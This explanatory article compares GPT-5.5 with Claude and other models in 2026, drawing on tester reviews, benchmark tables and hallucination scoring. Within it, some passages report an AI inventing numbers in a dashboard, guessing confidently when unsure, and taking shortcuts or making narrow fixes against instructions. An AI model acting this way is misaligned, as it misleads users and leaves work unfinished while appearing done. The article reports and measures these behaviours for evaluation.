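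Some developers routinely had Claude plan a new application or feature and build a first version, then used Codex to solve the hard problems and fix the bugs. One engineer said that Codex read a lot of the existing code and looked things up online before making a change that needed thought, while Opus 4.7 often took a quick look and started editing. Another engineer used Codex to review colleagues' code, hunt for bugs and write documentation, because it was better at understanding how code is structured.

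The firm also asked Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to each build a dashboard for its data on AI chips, and gave them one of its existing dashboards as an example. The example had a homepage with links to all the other tabs. Opus made a homepage that looked identical, while GPT-5.5 left it out. But GPT-5.5's data was much more accurate, though neither model got everything right on the first attempt. Opus made up many of its numbers and put Nvidia chips in charts that were supposed to show Google's.

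GPT-5.5's mistake is probably the less serious one for a firm that sells data. Anyone can see that a homepage is missing, and SemiAnalysis was sure that GPT-5.5 would have copied it if asked. An invented number is harder to catch, because someone has to check the chart against the spreadsheet. However, this was one job, and the Claude model was not the latest one.

Bugs in Claude Code also make the comparison harder to interpret. On the day GPT-5.5 came out, Anthropic published an account of three bugs, which SemiAnalysis says affected basically all Claude Code users. At least one was active from 4 March to 10 April, and another from 16 to 20 April. SemiAnalysis's engineers had noticed that Claude seemed worse, and they may have come to like Codex partly because of these bugs.

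Codex lacked two features that many of the engineers wanted and Claude Code offered: the ability to move a coding session from laptop to phone and back, and a fast mode that worked with a context window (the text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens. Codex had a fast mode, but its context window was 400,000 tokens, according to OpenAI. Anthropic did not yet have a fast mode for Opus 4.7, though, so engineers who cared most about speed had a reason to stay with Opus 4.6.

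OpenAI dealt with the phone problem within three weeks. Its *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026) announced a preview that let users follow Codex's work, approve commands and start new tasks from the ChatGPT mobile app. Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026) warned that people who approve an agent's actions on a small screen while doing something else may make more mistakes.

### What Every's testers chose

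Every's reviewers had access to Opus 4.7, so their comparison is closer. They found GPT-5.5 much faster, steadier and easier to trust with everyday professional work. Opus seemed to write better plans and showed better judgment about design and product details. It also made better PowerPoint slides and more ambitious prototypes. GPT-5.5 could be bland, and it struggled with the programming language Ruby.

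Five members of the team described how they would use GPT-5.5. Dan Shipper, the chief executive, made it his first choice for all coding and most other agent work. Naveen Naidu, who already relied on Codex, made the model his default for almost everything, including a Mac app, a login system and draft replies to customers. Katie Parrott, a writer, moved her writing to ChatGPT, which she had barely used for that purpose in almost a year. She thought GPT-5.5's drafts had a clearer structure and were easier to revise, though the transitions were still too smooth.

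The other two were less convinced. Mike Taylor trusted GPT-5.5 more for dashboards, course outlines and ordinary consulting documents, but kept Opus as his main model for its sharper writing and slides when work had to impress a client. Kieran Klaassen found that GPT-5.5 could build a product that had deep functions but lacked a coherent design, and wrote that "the details are often good; the whole can feel random."

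Every also has its own coding test, in which a model must rewrite a badly built program the way a senior engineer would. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 62.5 on its best run, Opus 4.7 at a similar effort level scored in the low 30s, and human senior engineers score in the high 80s and low 90s. The reviewers found that GPT-5.5 did best when it carried out a plan written by Opus 4.7. If the 62.5 came from such a run, it partly reflects Opus's plan.

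OpenAI quotes Shipper in its launch post for GPT-5.5, where he calls it "the first coding model I've used that has serious conceptual clarity." The post also describes how he tested it. After Shipper had spent days debugging a faulty app, one of his best engineers rewrote part of it. Shipper then went back to the broken version and asked the models to fix it. GPT-5.5 produced the same kind of rewrite as the engineer, and GPT-5.4 did not. Shipper's enthusiasm also appears in Every's review, so the review and the quotation are not independent evidence. The review still has some value, especially since two of its five testers preferred something else for their main work.

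### Office work

Outside software, the best-known early report came from the Bank of New York. Leigh-Ann Russell, its chief information officer, told Goldman that the bank was seeing better responses and "a really impressive hallucination resistance", meaning the model rarely made things up. She called this a step change. This matters because the bank has more than 220 uses for AI and can expand them faster once it trusts the answers.

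Russell gave no error rates and did not describe the tasks, so other firms can't tell whether they would see the same improvement. Her account also seems to conflict with DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, which reports that the model has difficulty distinguishing questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Both could be true if the bank mostly has the model work from documents the bank supplies, since a model can summarise a contract correctly and still get facts wrong when it answers from memory. Russell doesn't say whether the bank uses it this way.

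Shortcut (2026), a company that sells an AI agent for Excel, found GPT-5.5 the most accurate model on its own test at every effort level. It recommended the model for the hardest spreadsheet jobs, where a user can hand over the work and leave. But it thought Opus formatted spreadsheets more tastefully and was better for quick back-and-forth, and it kept Opus 4.6 as its product's default. Formatting may have mattered alongside accuracy because people often have to show their spreadsheets to others.

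OpenAI reported that its communications staff used GPT-5.5 in Codex to analyse six months of speaking requests and to check an agent that now handles the low-risk ones. It also said its finance team used Codex to review 24,771 tax forms (71,637 pages) and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say which model the finance team used or what else had changed since the previous year, so the example shows that Codex is useful for paperwork but provides little evidence about GPT-5.5.

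### "Line-by-line" comments

Some SemiAnalysis engineers said Codex "often listens too literally" and was still worse than Claude Code at working out what they wanted. Mowshowitz heard this complaint from his readers more often than any other. People usually give coding agents short, hasty instructions, so the problem comes up in ordinary use.

The mathematician Daniel Litt gave an example of this trait in an earlier model, GPT-5.2. When he asked it, in Codex, for "line-by-line" comments on a draft, it commented on every line. Most people who use that phrase want a close reading, with comments where something needs fixing. On a 400-line draft with 20 problems, a literal reading would produce 400 comments, and the author would have to search them for the 20 that matter.

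Yet Litt liked the behaviour. One bad line can ruin a mathematical proof, and a line without a comment could be either fine or unchecked. A comment on every line removes that doubt if the comments are good. Litt had seen less of this behaviour in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2.

Litt was replying to an OpenAI employee who posts on X as "roon". A user had complained that GPT-5.5 missed obvious intentions that Claude would have caught, and roon agreed that it was still mediocre at this and extremely literal. After Litt defended the trait, roon called it a trade-off, but added that the model sometimes takes no initiative without an actual command and that this would be a bad trait in an employee.

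OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.5*, presents the trait as an improvement. Under the heading of better instruction following, it says the model interprets prompts in "a literal and thorough manner". It advises developers to describe the result they want, how to recognise success and when the model should stop. It also recommends writing fresh prompts instead of reusing those written for older models. Older prompts often prescribe every step, and a model that follows every step faithfully may miss a better approach.

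This advice is compatible with the launch post, which invited users to hand over messy jobs with several parts, if the mess is in the material and not the instructions. Mollick's crowdfunding files were disorganised, but he asked Codex for a hypothesis, a test and a paper. SemiAnalysis supplied a tidy example but didn't state one thing it wanted, and GPT-5.5 did badly on that part.

### When literalness helps

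Willison (2026), a programmer with preview access, liked the same trait, writing in *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* that "it builds exactly what I ask for!" Experienced programmers know how to specify what they need, and they usually don't want surprises in the code.

Flores and Srivathsa (2026) tested GPT-5.5 for CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review. They found that when fixing bugs, it tended to make the smallest change that solved the problem and leave the surrounding system alone, which is useful when other programs depend on the code. But when a prompt was vague or based on a poor idea, the model tended to follow it, where an experienced colleague might have asked a question or objected.

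One SemiAnalysis engineer found the model too conservative and began to treat the words "narrow fix" in its output as a signal to check the work again. If a program makes the same mistake in five places and a user reports one of them, a narrow fix does what the user asked but leaves the other four mistakes in place.

CodeRabbit also tested GPT-5.5 on code review, a job with fairly clear instructions. On a large set of real reviews, it found 65% of the expected issues, compared with 55% for the company's existing system, which combines several models. It also wrote more comments, 722 compared with 558. Precision, roughly the share of comments that point to a real issue, rose only from 11.6% to 13.2%. Developers would catch more bugs but have more comments to read, most of which the test did not count as hits.

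### Did it stop too early?

People often mentioned laziness along with literalness, but they are different faults, because more precise instructions can prevent a literal misreading but won't help if the model skips them. A user named David Fendrich was pleased that GPT-5.5 had fixed a long-standing problem with his graphics drivers. But when he then invoked his own brainstorming instructions, the model ignored them and answered immediately until he pointed this out. Another user said it took shortcuts even when told not to.

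The evidence on whether GPT-5.5 stops work too early is mixed. The complaint predates GPT-5.5, and the Cursor forum thread *GPT-5-Codex is hesitant and stops* was about an earlier model that kept pausing for directions. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, said in OpenAI's launch post that GPT-5.5 stayed on task significantly longer than GPT-5.4. Truell has a commercial interest because he sells access to these models, but Shumer also found in *My GPT-5.5 Review* that GPT-5.5 kept working until a job was finished if it had a clear goal, enough context and a real way to check the result.

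Schmalbach, a software developer and paying user, relied on GPT-5.5 to stop at the right time when he left it working overnight at its highest effort level. It finished the task in an hour or two and stopped. When he gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same kind of instructions, it was still working when he woke up, because it kept finding more things to verify and more side jobs to start.

### Why use two models?

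GPT-5.5 follows instructions literally, which is a simple explanation for why people plan with Claude and then hand the work to Codex. Claude is better at inferring what a short request leaves out, and it writes those details into a plan. The plan gives GPT-5.5 the detailed instructions it handles best. In April, a user on X recommended talking to Opus and having it delegate "very explicit instructions" to Codex.

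Every's coding test fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A plan from any good model might have helped, including one that GPT-5.5 had written in a separate session. Finding out would require giving GPT-5.5 several plans for the same jobs without changing anything else. When using two models, GPT-5.5 will probably carry out Claude's plan carefully even if the plan is wrong, so the user should read it before handing it over.

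### Early testers and paying users

These reports are good evidence of GPT-5.5's habits and recurring faults. SemiAnalysis, CodeRabbit and an OpenAI employee all described its literalness, and OpenAI's guide confirms it, so one tester's bad luck is very unlikely to be the explanation. The reports are much weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 was better than Claude overall, because each team, like Mollick, chose its own tasks and knew which model it was judging.

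Early access could also have biased the reviews. Most of the testers were professionals used to writing careful prompts, so a model that takes instructions literally would trouble them less than someone who types one vague line. Many also run businesses that depend on access to new models. SemiAnalysis and CodeRabbit still criticised GPT-5.5, but the praise OpenAI quotes is harder to weigh. OpenAI's page of users' comments about Codex features David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, who wrote that going back to Opus 4.7 felt like "a big step backwards". Hansson programs in Ruby, a language Every had found GPT-5.5 weak at. Because the page collects praise, it can't show how many Ruby programmers agreed with him.

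Early reviews also can't show how a product performs over time. By mid-May some users were reporting that GPT-5.5 had got worse. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, people complained of ignored instructions and superficial edits, and several went back to older models. One had Claude Opus 4.8 direct GPT-5.5's work. OpenAI's support staff said the company had released a fix, but some users saw no improvement. Another user found the model faster than ever, with "no degradation at all".

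The head of the Codex team said on 15 May that it was investigating and had found nothing conclusive. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, said such reports sometimes mean that users have got used to the current level and want more. He may be right about some of them, but the explanation is convenient for the company and doesn't fit users who said the model now failed at tasks it used to manage. In early June a user in another forum thread, *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches* (2026), thought instead that GPT-5.4 had deteriorated and found that GPT-5.5 followed the same strict step-by-step routine well. Without saved tasks to rerun on the same settings, none of these users could show that a model had changed.

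## Was GPT-5.5 a large step or a small one?

OpenAI described GPT-5.5 both ways. The subtitle of its launch post was "A new class of intelligence for real work", and Axios reported that Greg Brockman called the model "a big step" at the press briefing. In the post's passage on cybersecurity, the company called it "an incremental but important step".

Reviewers disagreed too, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with different models. Some compared it with GPT-5.4, others with the models Anthropic and Google were selling, and others with the best model anyone had built, whether or not the public could use it. Based on the published scores, GPT-5.5 was clearly better than GPT-5.4, about level with Claude Opus 4.7, and probably weaker than Claude Mythos Preview.

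### Why some users hardly noticed

Brian Wang, who writes the technology news site NextBigFuture, considered GPT-5.5 good but not groundbreaking. Mollick was more enthusiastic in One Useful Thing, where he took the model as a sign that AI was still improving rapidly.

A developer who used GPT-5.5 in Codex for most of the day after its release wrote that it felt a lot like GPT-5.4. Part of the disappointment came from expecting a bigger jump, after weeks of predictions on X that OpenAI would overtake Anthropic in one go. But the developer also pointed to SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test on which GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by less than one percentage point.

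The same developer still preferred GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.7 for work in Codex. It made fewer changes that nobody had asked for, and it picked up on context that the prompt hadn't spelled out. (Many other users complained of the opposite.)

The developer was most bothered that OpenAI had retrained the base model and the result still felt like a polished GPT-5.4. One explanation is that OpenAI had not yet made full use of the new base. A gloomier one is that bigger training runs were no longer improving models much. The developer leaned towards the first and guessed that GPT-6 would show the benefit in six to nine months. GPT-6 Astra was out by September, slightly ahead of that guess, but we can't tell from a successor's quality how much of its improvement came from the base model.

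Matt Shumer, an early tester, had a different explanation for why a new model can feel like the old one. In a review dated 16 April, a week before the release, he wrote that GPT-5.5 was a large upgrade in capability but that he could barely feel it on many tasks, because GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 had already done his normal engineering work very well.

Shumer estimated that people would not need GPT-5.5's extra ability 99% of the time. He noticed the difference mostly on awkward or ambiguous jobs and on security. In his tests, GPT-5.5 found real vulnerabilities in code that earlier GPT models and Opus had missed, although it was not as strong as OpenAI's specialised security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in a good harness. The Opus version he used was presumably 4.6, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on the date of his review.

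Shumer didn't find everything better. GPT-5.5 Pro wrote in choppy one-sentence lines, which he couldn't reliably fix by changing the prompt. When he used it to draft a document for someone else, it included his private reasons for the wording.

His argument weakens the developer's complaint, since a day of ordinary coding is a poor test of the limits of a model's ability. But one could defend any disappointing model by saying the tasks were too easy. To find out whether the extra ability exists, someone has to test both models on tasks that the old one often fails.

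Impressions can also overstate a step. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called it "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". He found that its gain on a hard mathematics test matched the existing trend, and that it did not beat Grok 4, a rival model from xAI, on tests of abstract reasoning. Shumer nevertheless remembers GPT-5 as a "phase change", a stronger description than he gives GPT-5.5.

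### How much better than GPT-5.4?

OpenAI's launch table has dozens of scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. It leaves out Mythos Preview, but Buntz (2026), in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos*, compared OpenAI's figures with those Anthropic had published for Mythos. The table below combines some scores from both sources. All scores are percentages, and a dash means that neither source has a figure.

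| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 73.3 | 85.0 | 75.8 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27.1 | 35.4 | 22.9 | – |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.2 | 94.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 39.8 | 41.4 | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 82 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 57.7 | 58.6 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 75.0 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 79.6 |

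Whether GPT-5.5 looks like a large step or a small one depends on the benchmark. It gained 11.7 points on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the model has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. It gained 8.3 points on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a set of advanced mathematics problems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, it gained only 0.8 points.

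GPQA is a bad test for measuring this step because the models already score close to the maximum. Buntz describes it as "at saturation". GPT-5.4 already had 92.8%, so even a perfect model could have gained only 7.2 points. The practical limit may be lower, since some questions in any large exam are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. A test that is easy for two models can also hide a large gap between them. Mythos beat GPT-5.5 by only 0.9 points on GPQA, but by 15.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions.

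One way to allow for this is to measure the share of failures that disappeared. GPT-5.5's wrong answers on GPQA fell from 7.2% to 6.4%, and its unsolved share on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 72.9% to 64.6%. Both are reductions of about one ninth, even though the FrontierMath gain is much larger in percentage points. Failures on ARC-AGI-2 fell by 44%, so that gain looks large by either measure.

I wouldn't put much weight on small differences, however we count them.

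The two FrontierMath percentages are consistent with GPT-5.4 solving 13 of 48 problems and GPT-5.5 solving 17. Solving four more problems is progress, but another run could have given a slightly different result.

GPT-5.5 also gained little on three tests that were far from saturated, and these are better evidence for a modest step than GPQA is. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 failed more than 40% of the tasks, and GPT-5.5 gained only 0.9 points. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, the score went from 52.1% to 52.2%. On Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools, it rose by one point to 55.6%. The system card's four tests of AI self-improvement also suggest a modest step. An early reader noticed that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 on one, worse on another and about the same on the other two.

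The largest gains came with very long texts. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model must find one item among eight similar ones. With texts of 512,000 to one million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%. The developer who spent the day in Codex could not have seen this gain, because the context window there was too small for such texts and developers needed the API to use the full million tokens. With texts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, which more people use, the score on the same test fell slightly, from 86.0% to 83.1%.

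The step was also smaller for people who already had the Pro version. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, Pro's score fell from 58.7% to 57.2%. GPT-5.5 Pro made a clearer gain on GeneBench, a test of data analysis in genetics, where the score rose from 25.6% to 33.2%. The plain GPT-5.5 slightly beat GPT-5.4 Pro on ARC-AGI-2, so on that test a Plus subscriber got roughly what a Pro subscriber had before.

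OpenAI ran its GPT models at xhigh effort in a research environment and warned that ChatGPT's answers might differ slightly. The API's default was medium effort, which is lower than the effort used for the table.

Still, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 in nearly every row. It tied on one test of understanding images and scored lower only at three middle lengths of the long-text test. So many gains are unlikely to be due to luck, although OpenAI chose which tests to publish.

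The time between the releases matters too. Goldman saw GPT-5.5 as part of a shift towards continuous, incremental updates. A company that releases a model every seven weeks will usually make smaller steps than one that waits a year, even if both improve at the same rate. An 11.7-point gain on ARC-AGI-2 is large for seven weeks, though it would be unremarkable for a year's work.

### Better than what rivals were selling?

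The Decoder (2026) found GPT-5.5 ahead of its competitors on key benchmarks, but not on every benchmark. OpenAI's full table supports this. GPT-5.5 leads in 12 of the 20 rows that have scores for both it and Opus 4.7. This count is rough because several rows are variants of the same test, but it doesn't look like a clear victory for either model.

The shorter table near the top of OpenAI's post is more flattering to GPT-5.5, which beats Opus 4.7 in every row that has a score for both. SWE-Bench Pro, where Opus was ahead, appears only in the longer table near the end. OpenAI does give GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in the post's text, and says the model solved more tasks in a single pass "than previous models". This can only mean OpenAI's previous models, because Opus 4.7 had come out a week earlier and scored higher.

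Some rows include no rival models, as heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* also noted. One is Expert-SWE, OpenAI's internal test of coding jobs that would take a person a median of about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on it and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. This is some evidence of progress at OpenAI, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 compares with Anthropic's models. OpenAI also left other companies out of a customer-service test, with good reason, because they had adjusted their prompts and it had not.

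GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each won one of the two best-known coding tests in the table. GPT-5.5 won by 13.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose command-line jobs require a model to plan, try things and coordinate several tools. Opus won by 5.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where a model must change the code of an existing software project to fix a real problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers store code.

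Both results could be correct, since operating a computer through typed commands and repairing someone else's code are different skills. A team that mostly maintains a large program would have more reason to look at SWE-Bench Pro, if it trusts the scores.

### The dispute over SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI put an asterisk next to SWE-Bench Pro in its table. According to Buntz, the asterisk flags "evidence of memorization". The benchmark's problems come from real projects. If a model's training data included the published solutions, the model may be able to reproduce a fix without solving the problem, and a high score would partly reflect memorization.

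This is a reasonable concern, but OpenAI had an interest in raising it, because this was the coding test its model lost. The company also didn't publish an analysis of how much memorisation had affected any model's score, including that of GPT-5.5, which may have memorised solutions too.

Anthropic had gone further with Mythos. Buntz reports that Anthropic filtered out problems that models might have memorised and rescored the rest, and that Mythos kept its margin. This is the better evidence of the two, but a filter removes only the memorised answers it can detect, and Anthropic was checking its own model. The analysis also came out before GPT-5.5, so that margin was over older models.

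Memorisation alone would explain Opus 4.7's lead only if Opus had remembered the answers to about 6 more problems in every 100 than GPT-5.5 did, which is conceivable. Mythos would have to have remembered about 19 more in every 100, which is much harder to believe after Anthropic's filtering.

### Better than any model in existence?

Anthropic described Mythos in stronger terms than most of its models. Its *System Card* (2026) reports "a striking leap in scores on many evaluation benchmarks". SemiAnalysis considered Opus 4.7 a small improvement on Opus 4.6 and "not a step change". If GPT-5.5 was a modest step, so was Opus 4.7, the publicly available model it had to beat. The large step that spring was Mythos, which most people couldn't try.

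Buntz compared nine tests and gave Mythos a clean lead on six, which is a little generous. He counts OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, as a win for Mythos and GPQA as a tie, though Mythos leads by 0.9 points on both. Its lead on CyberGym, a security test, is only 1.2 points. Its convincing leads are on SWE-Bench Pro and the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam, though the companies gave their models different tools for the version that allows tools.

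Mythos probably also leads on GraphWalks, a test of following connections through a long text. Buntz calls this comparison soft because Anthropic combined texts of 256,000 tokens to one million into a single score of 80.0%, while OpenAI published separate scores of 73.7% and 45.4%. But any average of OpenAI's two scores is at most 73.7%, so the different grouping can't explain the lead.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos scored almost the same on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 82.7% and 82%, but the companies tested them in different harnesses, which can change a model's score. OpenAI used a specialised version of its Codex harness, and Anthropic used Terminus-2.

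Time limits also affect scores, because a model that is on its way to a correct solution still fails if it runs out of time. When Anthropic used a corrected version of the test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, and allowed four hours, Mythos scored 92.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 75.3% under the same conditions, almost exactly what OpenAI had reported for it on the older version. OpenAI didn't publish a matching run for GPT-5.5, but if its score also stayed close to the old one, Mythos would be well ahead. The tie in the headline scores is therefore no reason to think the two models were equal.

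GPT-5.5's best result against Mythos was on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1%, Mythos 86.9%, and the standard GPT-5.5 84.4%, so GPT-5.5 beat Mythos only with Pro's extra computation. Buntz notes that this test too has a contamination problem, meaning that answers may have leaked to the models.

The models were closest in cybersecurity. The gap on CyberGym was narrow, and GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multi-step attacks, according to the title of the institute's evaluation in gwern.net's *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*. Anthropic had withheld Mythos because of its cybersecurity skills. Two weeks later, OpenAI was selling a model with some of the same abilities, under tighter safeguards than before.

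When Fable 5 came out in June, OpenAI's customers could compare GPT-5.5 with something closer to Anthropic's best model, though Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners. OpenAI announced a better model of its own, GPT-5.6, on 26 June. *OpenAI reveals its most advanced GPT-5.6 model* (Mirchandani, 2026) describes tight limits on access to it, and GPT-5.5 remained the model most OpenAI customers could use until July.

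## What did independent tests show?

OpenAI and Anthropic each tested their own models under their own conditions. The company Artificial Analysis gives models from many developers the same prompts and marks the answers by the same rules. OpenAI let the company try GPT-5.5 before the release, and the company published its results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). On its Intelligence Index, GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort scored 60 points, while Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 each scored 57.

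### What goes into the index

Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of other tests, which the company replaces when they become too easy for models. Version 4.0, in use from January to June 2026, had ten tests in four categories, with each category worth a quarter of the total.

| Category | Tests |
|---|---|
| Agents | GDPval-AA (documents, spreadsheets and other office work), τ²-Bench Telecom (technical support for phone customers) |
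| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (command-line jobs), SciCode (scientific programming) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (recall of facts), AA-LCR (reasoning over long texts), IFBench (following instructions) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond, CritPt (unpublished physics problems) |

GPT-5.5 leads the index by 3 points, the same amount a model would gain by scoring 12 points higher in one of the four categories and no higher in the other three.

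GPT-5.5 had the highest average on the index because it placed high on most of the ten tests, though it led only two outright, Terminal-Bench Hard and GDPval-AA. On CritPt and AA-LCR, only other OpenAI models beat it, and on three more tests it came second to Gemini. It also led APEX-Agents-AA, a test of professional-service tasks that isn't part of the index.

GPT-5.5 led GDPval-AA by a slim margin. In that test, two models do the same office task and another AI model picks the better result. These results determine each model's Elo score, and the gap between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. GPT-5.5 scored 1,785, about 30 points more than Opus 4.7 and about 470 more than Gemini. By the usual Elo formula, it would win about 54% of comparisons with Opus and about 94% with Gemini.

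GPT-5.5 gained 7 points over GPT-5.4 on τ²-Bench Telecom, but top scores on that test were close to the maximum. By mid-May, two "Flash" models (developers' name for their smaller, faster versions) scored about 99%, according to Mikhail Doroshenko's newsletter on benchmark results.

The 60 points also depend on the effort setting. At medium effort, the default in the API, GPT-5.5 scored the same as the best Claude on sale, Opus 4.7, at maximum effort, and it cost much less.

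### Could the lead be luck?

A 3-point lead on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index is probably too large to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis estimates that chance moves a model's score by less than 1% either way, based on more than ten repeats with certain models. That estimate is for a later version of the index, so the conclusion assumes that version 4.0 was about as steady. A commenter who quoted the estimate in the forum thread *This is really a great achievement* complained that the company doesn't publish the data behind it. The complaint is fair, since outsiders have to take the figure on trust.

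The choice of tests affects the scores more than chance does. In June the company moved to version 4.1, which has harder agent tests and gives them more weight. GPT-5.5's score fell from 60 to 55 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's fell from 57 to 46, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The change tripled GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini, from 3 points to 9. Both sets of tests are defensible. The June figures are more useful for readers who mostly want an agent, and AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5.5 did both very well and very badly, is more useful for those who want a model for looking up facts.

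### Record knowledge, frequent guessing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. Models have to answer from memory, without searching the web. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one.

A second AI model then sorts the answers into four groups. For one question, the tested model must give the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 as wrong, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

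Three scores come out of this:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the partly correct and unattempted ones count in the divisor.
- The Omniscience Index is correct answers minus wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

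GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the highest accuracy anyone had recorded on the test. Its hallucination rate was 86%, compared with 36% for Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

These figures are compatible because the hallucination rate covers only the questions GPT-5.5 did not get right. Out of 100 questions, it got 57 right and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43, or about 37. The remaining 6 were refusals or partly correct answers. Subtracting 37 from 57 gives 20, the Omniscience Index that *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported. The same article gives an index of 26 for Opus and 33 for Gemini. Those scores and the two models' hallucination rates are enough to calculate how many questions each got right and wrong.

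| Out of 100 questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 57 | 46 | 55 |
| Wrong | 37 | 20 | 22 |
| Declined or partly correct | 6 | 35 | 22 |
| Omniscience Index | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Wrong answers per 100 right or wrong answers | 39 | 30 | 29 |

(Some columns don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

Most users would care most about the last row. When GPT-5.5 gave a definite answer to one of these questions, it was wrong 39% of the time, compared with 30% for Opus. That is clearly worse, but the gap is much smaller than the hallucination rates of 86% and 36% suggest. Those rates leave out everything a model gets right, so they measure what it does when it doesn't know the answer, but not how often that happens.

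The hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from January, defines it as wrong answers divided by total answers. That can't be right, because the article also gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

Like GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview combined wide knowledge with constant guessing, and its best accuracy was 56%, compared with 57% for GPT-5.5, according to Artificial Analysis.

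Most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 on AA-Omniscience came from knowledge, with only a modest improvement in hallucination. Developers can improve what a model knows without improving its ability to recognize what it knows. Jackson and colleagues, following earlier research, attribute this to the way most benchmarks are scored. If a blank and a wrong answer both get zero, a guess can only help. A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains an average of 0.2 points by guessing. On AA-Omniscience, a wrong answer loses a full point, so the same guess averages 0.2 minus 0.8, or −0.6 points. A model should therefore answer only when it is at least 50% sure, and GPT-5.5 evidently answered when it was far less sure than that.

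Guessing may have helped GPT-5.5 set the record, but most of its 11-point advantage over Opus probably reflects real knowledge. To reach 57%, Opus would have needed correct answers to about a third of the questions that it declined or got partly right. Blind guesses would rarely succeed because the answers are names, dates and numbers, with no options to choose from. GPT-5.5's 2-point advantage over Gemini is weaker evidence of greater knowledge, since Gemini could have closed that gap with a few lucky guesses.

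The one-point penalty for each wrong answer is also a choice. With a half-point penalty, GPT-5.5 would score about 39 and pass Opus at 36, though Gemini would still lead with 44. With a two-point penalty, GPT-5.5 would fall to about −17, while Opus and Gemini would stay above zero. The half-point penalty is acceptable for brainstorming, but a lawyer checking a citation needs something closer to the two-point penalty.

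A low hallucination rate isn't enough by itself either. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the Omniscience Index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in 2025. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate in September 2026 was 1%, from a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. A model gets a rate that low by declining nearly every question it can't answer, and a model that small can answer few questions. By then Claude Fable 5.1 had raised the accuracy record to 67%.

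OpenAI's newer models did better. In the same September results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led the Omniscience Index with 44 points, more than twice GPT-5.5's score. No model was more than 67% accurate, so GPT-6 Astra answered at most about 23 questions in 100 incorrectly, compared with GPT-5.5's 37. The comparison is rough because in August Artificial Analysis changed the AI model that marks the answers.

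For all of these scores, the test's makers picked questions because they were hard for leading models, and the models had no web search. GPT-5.5 would make far fewer errors on everyday questions or with a search tool. But its tendency to answer anyway matters most on obscure questions, where users are least able to spot a mistake.

### The vending machine

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, haggles with suppliers, pays daily fees and deals with late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money the model has at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

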